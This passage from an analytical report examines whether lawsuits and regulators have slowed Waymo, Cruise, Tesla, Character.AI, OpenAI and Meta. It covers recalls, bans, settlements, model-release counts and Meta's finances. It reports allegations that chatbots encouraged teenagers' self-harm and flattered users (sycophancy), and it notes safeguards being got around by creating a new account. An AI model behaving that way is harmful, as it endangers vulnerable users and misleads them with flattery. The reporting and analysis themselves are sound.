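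Concealment seems to have damaged Cruise more than the crash did. Regulators that issue permits depend on what companies report, so Cruise could not expect to run driverless cars in a state whose officials no longer trusted its account of a crash.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. A year later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, though no freeway incident had hurt anyone.

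In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on June 8 to issue a recall, and began installing new software on June 16. It started returning to freeways on June 25.

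The fix did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. The DMV singled out two events. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

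The ban took effect on November 11, six days after the Burlingame incident. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and said the problem had returned "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions," according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

The ban has no end date. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo has to show its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return to freeways. Unlike in a lawsuit, the company has to prove that its product is safe, and it loses revenue until it does. That gives Waymo a reason to hurry, but also to fix the problem properly, since a third failure would be hard to explain.

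A private injury suit could not have done this, because nobody had an injury to sue over. Waymo may still have had liability in mind when it restricted its own cars in April and May. It owns the whole fleet and would have no careless driver to share the blame if a car hit a road worker. But it also needed California's permission to operate, and we can't tell from its actions which concern mattered more.

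The ban narrowed Waymo's service but did not end it. The company still carries passengers on city streets and can test on freeways with a specialist in the car. Even so, for people hoping to slow a risky technology, the ban is a stronger result than a new warning label, because the state reversed part of a release that was already a year old.

### Days for permits, years for verdicts

The table shows how long each response took, measured from the incident or, if no single incident prompted the response, from the opening of the official case.

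| Response | Starting point | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo restricts its own freeway driving | May 18, 2026, incidents | 1 day |
| California bars Waymo from freeways | November 5, 2026, incident | 6 days |
| Arizona suspends Uber's tests | March 2018 death | 8 days |
| Waymo files a second recall over closed lanes | November 5, 2026, incident | 14 days |
| Waymo decides on its first construction-zone recall | May 18, 2026, incidents | 21 days |
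| California suspends Cruise's permits | October 2023 injury | 22 days |
| Tesla recalls Autopilot | Federal investigation opens, August 2021 | 28 months |
| Tesla drops the name Autopilot in California | DMV's accusation, July 2022 | about 43 months |
| Jury finds Tesla partly liable | April 2019 crash | 75 months |

Regulators acted within weeks when they could suspend a company's permission first and let it argue afterwards. The two slow government cases both involved Tesla, which did not need permission to put Autopilot on the road. NHTSA had to build a case that the system was defective, and the DMV had to take its complaint through a hearing, where Tesla could contest it much as it would in court.

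The choice of starting point also makes California's response look faster than it was. The DMV had known about similar incidents since May, almost six months before the ban. The agency may have waited because Waymo had already pulled its cars off the freeway and promised a fix.

A company that owns its cars and can update them remotely can carry out a recall quickly, but the fix may be inadequate. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it filed its November recall. Waymo has had a similar problem with cars passing stopped school buses. After an incident in September 2025, it released new software that November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists that release as the cutoff for affected vehicles. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry because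 cars were still passing stopped buses, and most of the violations had come after the fix.

Waymo responded faster to flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* dates both an empty Waymo car's encounter with a flooded stretch of road and the company's first operational changes to April 20, 2026. Keeping cars away from floods is easier than training them to drive through a construction zone, so a company can do it the same day.

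Liability is also supposed to deter carelessness before a crash, so judging it by the time from crash to verdict is somewhat unfair. But a company learns what a crash will cost from earlier verdicts, and Tesla sold Autopilot for almost ten years before it lost a major case. Tesla updated the software many times in those years, and it had already begun carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin, Texas, by the time the jury assessed the design of McGee's 2019 car.

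## Chatbot makers: product changes after lawsuits and the pace of model releases

Chatbot makers have responded to lawsuits faster than Tesla did. Character.AI decided to end open-ended chat for minors a year after a mother sued it over her son's death, and OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after a similar suit. Both companies acted before any jury had ruled against them. But both also faced regulators and new laws, and the suits don't seem to have slowed the release of new AI models.

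### Character.AI shuts minors out of open-ended chat

Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters, many modeled on figures from films and television. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had spent months talking to one of these characters, died by suicide. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology.

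| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia sues. The same week, Character.AI announces a pop-up with a suicide hotline and a reminder after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue. Days later, the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | Parents can get a weekly email about a teenager's activity |
| May 21, 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
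| September 2025 | More families sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they protect children |
| October 13, 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |
| October 28, 2025 | Two US senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chat for users under 18 |
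| November 25, 2025 | The ban takes full effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and several other families |

The May 2025 ruling mattered beyond this case because software makers often argue that they provide a service rather than a product. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for those about the ideas or expressions in it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open after the ruling. The two accounts are compatible because the judge was deciding a motion to dismiss and could have returned to the question later, but the case settled first.

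Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, hoped the ruling would force Silicon Valley to "pump the brakes." Five months later, Character.AI barred minors from its main product and left them with more limited features, such as guided stories. This ban goes further than anything Meta has accepted. Character.AI could also bear the loss, since it said that minors made up less than 10 percent of its users.

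The lawsuits clearly prompted the first round of changes, which came within days of the complaints. The reason for the ban is less certain. In its announcement, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators and didn't mention Garcia. California's new law can't fully explain the ban, because a company could comply and keep its teenage users. The law requires measures such as a procedure for handling talk of suicide and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human. But it also lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so keeping those users would have become more expensive in January 2026.

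The earlier safeguards had also failed in tests. In September 2025 two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported on 50 hours of conversations from accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, more than one every five minutes. Both groups campaign for stricter rules, and their testers were looking for harmful interactions. Still, these results gave the company, which had spent a year adding safeguards, reason to doubt that another filter would protect it in court.

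The lawsuits most likely made minors expensive to serve, and regulators and legislators then made that expense look permanent. The settlements, whose terms are confidential, can't have caused the ban because it took effect about six weeks before them, although the companies may already have been negotiating.

### What OpenAI changed after the Raine suit

According to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. They claim that the chatbot encouraged their son to harm himself and told him how.

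| Date | What OpenAI did | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users | Users complained |
| August 4, 2025 | Added reminders to take a break | Critics warned about users' emotional dependence |
| August 26, 2025 | Said parental controls were coming | The Raines sued that day |
| September 16, 2025 | Announced a system to predict users' ages | Matthew Raine testified in the Senate that day, and the FTC had sent its order five days earlier |
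| September 29, 2025 | Introduced parental controls | California's legislature had passed the chatbot bill |
| January 20, 2026 | Began introducing age prediction | California's law had taken effect on January 1 |
| February 13, 2026 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A court had grouped 12 suits together ten days earlier |
| August 2026 | Introduced ChatGPT for Teens | Florida had sued in June |

The parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice mode. OpenAI may also alert the parent if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI launched the controls 34 days after the Raines sued. In early September it said the work had already been underway. This is believable because five weeks is a short time to design and test such a system. The suit probably brought the launch forward, but OpenAI might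 well have added parental controls within a year without it.

OpenAI does not credit the lawsuits for its product changes. It said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation." This statement is weak evidence about its motives, because a defendant has little to gain from saying publicly that a lawsuit made its product safer.

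Adding safety features during a lawsuit could increase a company's legal risk. California doesn't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court held in 1974 that this protection doesn't cover strict liability. If a court treats ChatGPT as a product, the families suing OpenAI could argue that the parental controls show a safer design was possible. People in the medical device industry gave a similar worry as a reason for delaying new designs during litigation. OpenAI made its changes anyway, perhaps because the harm to its reputation from doing nothing would have been worse than the legal risk.

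In the fall of 2025 OpenAI was trying to restructure its for-profit business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object, which gave them leverage that the Raines lacked. On September 5 they wrote to OpenAI about the deaths of users and told it to improve safety. No public evidence shows whether this letter or the Raines' suit had more influence on the parental controls.

### Why GPT-4o left ChatGPT

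Retiring a model is a much bigger step than adding parental controls. It could also matter more to the plaintiffs, because parental controls would not have helped in most of the first cases. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the eight cases in the original request to group the suits. Only two of the eight involved minors. Five involved deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

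All eight complaints challenged ChatGPT's design more generally. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed to its memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Critics associated these traits most with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had improved on it. It didn't mention the lawsuits. There is good reason to believe this explanation, because OpenAI had first removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, which was 19 days before the Raines sued. OpenAI then restored the model for paying customers because users complained.

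OpenAI wanted to retire GPT-4o before the litigation began, so the lawsuits at most affected the date. The lawsuits may have made the company less willing to give in when users protested a second time. OpenAI gave up little by removing GPT-4o, as Snap gave up little by removing its speed filter, so even a modest legal risk could have affected the timing.

The fastest withdrawal came before anyone had sued over the trait in question. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised obviously bad ideas. Users mocked the results online, and OpenAI began reversing the update within days, faster than any court could have acted.

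### How well the new safeguards work

Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, got around ChatGPT's parental controls in about five minutes in October 2025 by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. OpenAI's age-prediction system is meant to close this gap by looking at how a person uses ChatGPT instead of relying on the age they enter. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults. That would exceed the 10 percent limit that Meta eventually has to meet for 16- and 17-year-olds.

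In the fall of 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53 percent of them and GPT-4o to 43 percent. OpenAI objected that the group had used the version for software developers, which lacked ChatGPT's extra protections, and said it had since updated the model. The objection is fair for teenagers using the app, but the results still suggest that the underlying model hadn't become safer on these subjects when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o.

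Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested ChatGPT and three rival chatbots as teenagers might use them. In November 2025 they reported that the chatbots had become better at responding to explicit statements about suicide but still missed warning signs that emerged gradually over a long conversation. This is a serious weakness because the lawsuits mostly describe conversations that went on for weeks or months. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges.

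None of these tests covers ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections," according to Platformer's report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The claim is relative to rivals, several of which have also done badly in tests.

One recent suit concerns a death that occurred after most of these changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls and two months after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), his father alleges that the chatbot had romanticized death in conversations about ancient philosophy and did not end the conversation when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. If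 that is accurate, the problem wasn't confined to one old model. The case also illustrates the limits of parental controls, since the father says the family never worried about ChatGPT and had no reason to look for any.

### The cases against OpenAI since then

On November 6, 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of teenagers and adults. The groups said OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) described the suits as the possible beginning of a mass dispute.

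On February 3, 2026, a state judge agreed to group 12 cases in San Francisco. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order stopped every case until a new judge took over, including that of the Raines, who had sued months before most of the other plaintiffs. OpenAI had already asked for a pause itself.

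Six months later the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still settling who would lead the plaintiffs' side. He appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee and warned them to work together, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. Microsoft is also a defendant. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, and OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o several times. Schulman doesn't appear to have set a trial date, and no court has decided whether the model was defective.

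The main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would defeat the strict liability claims. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a Minnesota law journal article, points out that courts have usually seen software as a service. But the families have also sued for negligence, and courts judge most design claims by a test much like negligence. Losing the product-or-service dispute would hurt the families less than failing to prove that ChatGPT caused a death. In its response to the Raines, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had gotten around its safeguards.

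Other suits concern violence against third parties, the kind of harm for which liability matters most in economic theory. The estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself is suing OpenAI in federal court, and a bank representing the mother's estate is suing in state court (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 seven families sued over a school shooting in Canada, alleging that OpenAI knew of the shooter's violent conversations and decided not to warn the police (Field 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

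One private plaintiff did get a quick order. In April 2026 a woman told OpenAI that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT in a stalking campaign, and the company suspended his account. She sued the next day to keep him from getting it back. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a San Francisco judge ordered that the account stay blocked and that her lawyers receive his chat logs. Her lawyer said the judge acted in less than one business day. A court can therefore act within days to prevent an injury, but this order affected only one account, which OpenAI had already suspended.

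### The states' suits

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. It calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own courts. The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints share much of their text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

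Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, connects the suits with Meta's settlement two months earlier, which gave the states a model to follow. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, but only eight are suing OpenAI, and all but one of them are Republicans.

The states mainly argue that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They also say the company collected children's data without proper consent and made its models flattering to keep people talking. They accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

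A claim about deception may do little to slow a launch, because a company can resolve it by changing what it says. Tesla resolved California's case by dropping a name and kept selling the same cars. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT safe for children of 13 and over, part of the states' case would no longer apply to future models, even if the models stayed the same. The claim about testing could affect launches more, since a judge could in theory require particular tests before each one, though no court has yet done so.

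OpenAI answered that it wants to work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." Meta made a similar appeal when it settled.

### GPT-4o's week of safety testing

The plaintiffs' most direct claim about release timing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Raines allege that Altman moved up the launch to beat Google's announcement of new Gemini models, and that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. The *Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for them, begins with a claim of strict liability for defective design.

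This claim has some independent support. In July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush through the tests to meet the launch date. An unnamed employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI told the newspaper that it hadn't cut corners on safety but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

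Those accounts make it fairly likely that the testing was rushed, but they don't establish that Google's event was the reason. OpenAI could have been keeping to a date it had chosen earlier. The two sides are also partly addressing different questions, since a company can finish every test on its list in a week and still do the tests badly.

It is harder to show that more time would have prevented the deaths. The rushed tests that employees described were for catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. They weren't designed to find out how GPT-4o would treat a depressed teenager after months of conversation. Even with a long delay, testers might have missed that problem if none of them had been looking for it.

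OpenAI had some warning. Its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o said early testers had used language suggesting they were forming a bond with the model, and called for more study of emotional reliance. But the report came out three months after the launch, when millions of people were already using the model.

A jury may therefore have to decide whether a careful company would have tested long, emotional conversations before May 2024. This argument is promising for anyone who wants liability to affect release dates, because if the families win on it, every developer will have a reason to run such a test before launching, even if it takes weeks. A verdict based only on ChatGPT's features would give developers much less reason to delay a launch.

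So far there is little sign that the accusation of rushed testing has made companies test for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. By then the press had already criticized OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, but neither the Raines nor any other family had sued over it.

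### Counting model releases

If lawsuits slowed AI developers, the gaps between their models might grow longer. The table lists the first release under each new version number by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It leaves out later models with the same number, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released a month after Gemini 3 Pro. The counts for 2026 are minimums.

| Period | New versions | Count | Main legal events |
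|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | Gemini 1.5 (Feb. 15), Claude 3 (Mar. 4), Llama 3 (Apr. 18), GPT-4o (May 13), Claude 3.5 (June 20) | 5 | None |
| July–December 2024 | Llama 3.1 (July 23), o1 (Sept. 12), Llama 3.2 (Sept. 25), Llama 3.3 (Dec. 6), Gemini 2.0 (Dec. 11) | 5 | Garcia sues (Oct. 22) |
| January–June 2025 | o3 (Jan. 31), Claude 3.7 (Feb. 24), GPT-4.5 (Feb. 27), Gemini 2.5 (Mar. 25), Llama 4 (Apr. 5), GPT-4.1 (Apr. 14), o4 (Apr. 16), Claude 4 (May 22) | 8 | Garcia's case survives (May 21) |
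| July–December 2025 | Claude 4.1 (Aug. 5), GPT-5 (Aug. 7), Claude 4.5 (Sept. 29), GPT-5.1 (Nov. 12), Gemini 3 (Nov. 18), GPT-5.2 (Dec. 11) | 6 | Raines sue (Aug. 26); seven more suits (Nov. 6) |
| January–June 2026 | GPT-5.3, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 (Feb.), GPT-5.4 (Mar.), Muse Spark, Claude 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (Apr.) | at least 7 | Court groups 12 cases (Feb. 3); Florida sues (June 1) |
| July–November 2026 | GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4 (in use by Oct.), Muse Wonder (Oct. 12), Claude 5.2 (Nov. 9), GPT-6.2 (Nov.) | at least 6 | Eight states sue (Oct. 14) |

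The four companies released ten new versions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and at least 13 in the first 11 months of 2026. There is no sign of a slowdown in these numbers. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 six days after seven plaintiffs accused it of releasing GPT-4o too early, and GPT-5.2 followed 29 days later. Between the two launches, Altman declared an internal "code red" because of competition from Google's Gemini 3.

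This way of counting leaves out many of the models released in the fall of 2026. Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Three of them were called Gemini 4, so they share a single entry in the table. If every general-purpose model counts separately, the four companies released at least eight in those seven weeks, compared with about three in the same weeks of 2024 and three in 2025.

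Google had been a defendant in the Garcia case and settled it that January. The suit evidently didn't discourage Google from releasing models, but it concerned another company's chatbot, and Google had much less at stake than Character.AI.

OpenAI is a better test, since it has faced by far the most suits over its own model. It released six new versions in the year before the Raines sued. Medical device makers became about 40 percent less likely to apply to market a new device during mass litigation. A similar drop would have meant three or four new OpenAI versions in the year after the suit, but the company released at least five in the first eight months. Anthropic, which has faced few suits over injuries to users, released three in the year before the Raines' suit and at least three in the year after.

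OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have frozen its product line, unlike the device makers. The difference makes sense because nearly all of OpenAI's business depends on having a competitive model. Plaintiffs also blame GPT-4o specifically, so releasing a new model lets the company argue that it has replaced the one at issue.

### What the count can't show

The companies might have released models even faster without the lawsuits. AI now writes much of their code, investors have given them far more money, and each is responding to the others' launches. Any of these could have sped up releases enough to hide a delay caused by legal risk. If a lawyer had persuaded OpenAI to hold GPT-5.2 for two weeks, for example, the table would not show it.

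The comparison with Anthropic can't settle this either. Two companies are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Anthropic's lawyers read the same complaints as OpenAI's. If the suits made both companies more careful, the difference between them would not measure that effect.

Version numbers are also a poor measure of pace. GPT-5 was a much larger change than GPT-5.1, and companies now release smaller updates more often, which can make the pace look faster than it is. Releasing smaller updates might even be more cautious, because a company can learn from a small change before making a bigger one. Counting versions also doesn't show how long each model was tested, which may matter more to safety than its release date.

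### Releases that companies delayed or withheld

No major developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or canceled a model because of an American injury suit. Developers have held back models and features for other reasons, including legal ones.

In the clearest example, Meta said in July 2024 that it would not offer its next image-processing Llama models in the European Union because of what it called the unpredictable regulatory environment there. The dispute was largely about whether Meta could train AI on Europeans' posts. As with Google's selfie app in Illinois, the models were available elsewhere, so legal risk affected where Meta released them and not when it finished them.

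OpenAI removed a ChatGPT voice called Sky in May 2024, within days of demonstrating GPT-4o. The actress Scarlett Johansson thought the voice sounded like hers, and her lawyers had written to the company twice. OpenAI denied imitating her and said it had paused the voice out of respect. The letters very probably influenced the decision, but the company kept the rest of GPT-4o and had other voices to offer.

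Safety concerns have also led companies to delay or restrict entire models. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more tests, noting that it couldn't take the weights back once people had them. It released the model on August 5. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Either company may also have been thinking of lawsuits, since a hospital whose computers were attacked using its model could try to sue, but neither gave that as its reason.

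The most suggestive case is OpenAI's plan to let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. In October 2025 Altman said the feature would arrive that December. OpenAI postponed it into 2026, then postponed it again, saying it had more important work to do. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. By then OpenAI was defending a dozen suits that accused it of encouraging emotional dependence, and its system for recognizing minors still made mistakes. If that system had let a 15-year-old into a sexual conversation, plaintiffs would have had strong evidence against the company. Legal risk is a plausible reason for the decision, but concerns among staff and investors could also explain it. OpenAI kept releasing new models throughout this period.

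## Company accounts, share prices and insurance as evidence

OpenAI may have kept releasing models during its lawsuits because the claims were too small to matter to a company of its size. Investors and insurers lose money if they misjudge whether claims are large enough to matter, so their behavior is useful evidence. Most of this evidence concerns Meta, which has faced the largest awards and publishes its finances every quarter.

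### The awards compared with Meta's earnings

Meta (2026) reported 2025 revenue of $201 billion and an operating profit, which is profit after running costs but before interest and tax, of $83.3 billion. The table shows how long Meta took to earn each sum at that rate.

| Award or settlement | Amount | In revenue | In operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict for K.G.M. | $6 million | 16 minutes | 38 minutes |
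| New Mexico's two child safety awards | $942 million | 1.7 days | 4 days |
| Main settlement with the states, at most | $17.2 billion | 31 days | 75 days |
| New Mexico's privacy penalty | $25 billion | 45 days | 110 days |

YouTube owes part of the Los Angeles award, so Meta's share is even smaller. The most Meta could owe the states, spread over ten years, would come to about 0.9 percent of its 2025 revenue each year.

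Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who stayed out of the settlement, called it "peanuts" (So, 2026, *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*). The director of an advocacy group told Schuettler that even the $25 billion penalty was "a drop in the bucket." That is an exaggeration, since the penalty equals almost four months of operating profit, and few executives would ignore a cost of that size if they expected to pay it.

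Because Meta pays the settlement in installments, the full $11.66 billion costs it only about $8.3 billion in today's money, at a discount rate of 10 percent. After the first guaranteed installment, the other nine are due each January from 2027, according to PPC Land. Delay raises the cost of the privacy penalty in today's money, because the interest on it is higher than the discount rate. If Meta lost a four-year appeal, it would owe $40 billion, worth about $27 billion today.

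However, total revenue is a poor guide to deterrence. If a $1 million repair would prevent a $6 million award, the repair saves $5 million whether the company's revenue is $20 million or $200 billion. Size matters for other reasons, because a large company can pay the award but its executives may give little attention to a sum that barely affects its results.

Meta's revenue from teenagers is a better comparison for the settlement. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues estimated in 2023 that Instagram had earned about $4 billion the previous year from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. They used public data because Meta doesn't publish the figure. The guaranteed installments come to about $1.17 billion a year, a substantial 29 percent of that estimate. But Meta owes them for past conduct, and the amount won't change with the hours teenagers spend on its apps next year, so the installments deter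 Meta only by showing what another case might cost.

### What Meta told investors

In January 2026 Meta warned investors that trials over young users "may ultimately result in a material loss." Such warnings are usually weak evidence. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so companies list many risks that never materialize. The risk Meta described did materialize. Meta (2026) reported $2.4 billion of legal charges for the second quarter, though its announcement didn't name the cases. Its third-quarter results, published in October, were worse because they included the settlement with the states (Meta, 2026).

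| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60.8 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Legal charges that Meta singled out | $2.4 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating profit | $18.8 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Operating profit without those charges | $21.2 billion | $22.9 billion |
| Capital spending | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |

Meta raised its planned capital spending, most of which goes to data centers and other equipment for AI, while it was incurring these legal costs. In January it expected to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026. By October it expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The midpoint rose by $15 billion, more than the legal charges of both quarters combined.

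In the third quarter, Meta spent $2.1 billion more than its business brought in. Only about $1.7 billion of the settlement was due by the end of September, so it can't explain the whole shortfall. Meta said it would move money out of its virtual reality business and create a new class of stock to keep paying for AI (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). It had released its Muse Wonder model the week before. The legal bills don't appear to have slowed Meta's work on AI, though none of these cases was about its AI models.

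The size of the third-quarter charge also helps explain why Meta urged its rivals to accept similar terms, even though their agreement could cost it another $5 billion. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. Meta recorded $9.9 billion, less than even the $12.7 billion it had guaranteed, probably because it discounted later installments to their present value. It evidently did not consider the extra $5 billion probable, so it seems to have doubted that its rivals would sign.

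*Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's quarterly filing includes a reserve for the $25 billion privacy penalty but does not disclose the reserve's size. The reserve was probably far smaller than the penalty. Excluding the settlement from the third quarter, and legal charges and severance pay from the second, Meta's costs rose by only $3.3 billion between the two quarters. If the third-quarter costs include the reserve, it is unlikely to exceed a few billion dollars. Meta's lawyers had argued for a penalty of at most about $3.4 billion.

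When Meta announced the settlement, it told investors to expect the charge but left its other forecasts unchanged and gave no estimate of the advertising revenue it might lose from the new limits on teenagers. Those forecasts covered only 2026, and the two-hour limit isn't due until late February 2027, so they don't show that the limits will cost Meta little. A loss could first appear in Meta's 2027 results, but it may be hard to see. If the limits cost Instagram a quarter of the $4 billion that Raffoul and colleagues estimated, Meta's total revenue would fall by about half a percent.

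### What share prices can reveal

New Mexico had argued that Meta would change only if a penalty hurt its share price. After the judge announced the $25 billion award on October 21, the shares traded about 2 percent higher. They closed up 0.47 percent, according to the Korean news report *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진* (정, 2026). They rose nearly 7 percent more that evening, after Meta had published its quarterly results.

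Those results also got a mixed reception. Patton (2026), in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, compared earnings of $7.40 a share, excluding the charge, with a forecast of $5.46. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) put profit at almost 50 percent below expectations. Meta had announced the charge in August, and probably some analysts had included it in their forecasts while others had not. If the $5.46 forecast already included part of the charge, comparing it with earnings that exclude the charge makes Meta's quarter look better than it was.

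Economists use an event study to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a share price. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then calculate the difference on the day of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the shares' usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and b is the percentage they usually move for each 1 percent move in the market. If a is zero, b is 1.2 and the market rises by 1 percent, the shares should rise by 1.2 percent. If they rise by 2 percent, the abnormal return is 0.8 percent.

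For a company as large as Meta, this method can detect only enormous penalties. Meta was worth about $1.8 trillion in October, so an unexpected bill for $25 billion should lower its value by about 1.4 percent. Assuming its abnormal returns typically vary by 2 percent from day to day, researchers could not distinguish that drop from an ordinary bad day. By the usual statistical standard, they would need a fall of about 4 percent, or roughly $70 billion. Lerner and Rafert's study of the Cablevision ruling could detect a smaller effect because it averaged returns across 25 companies, which reduced the influence of chance movements in any one company's shares.

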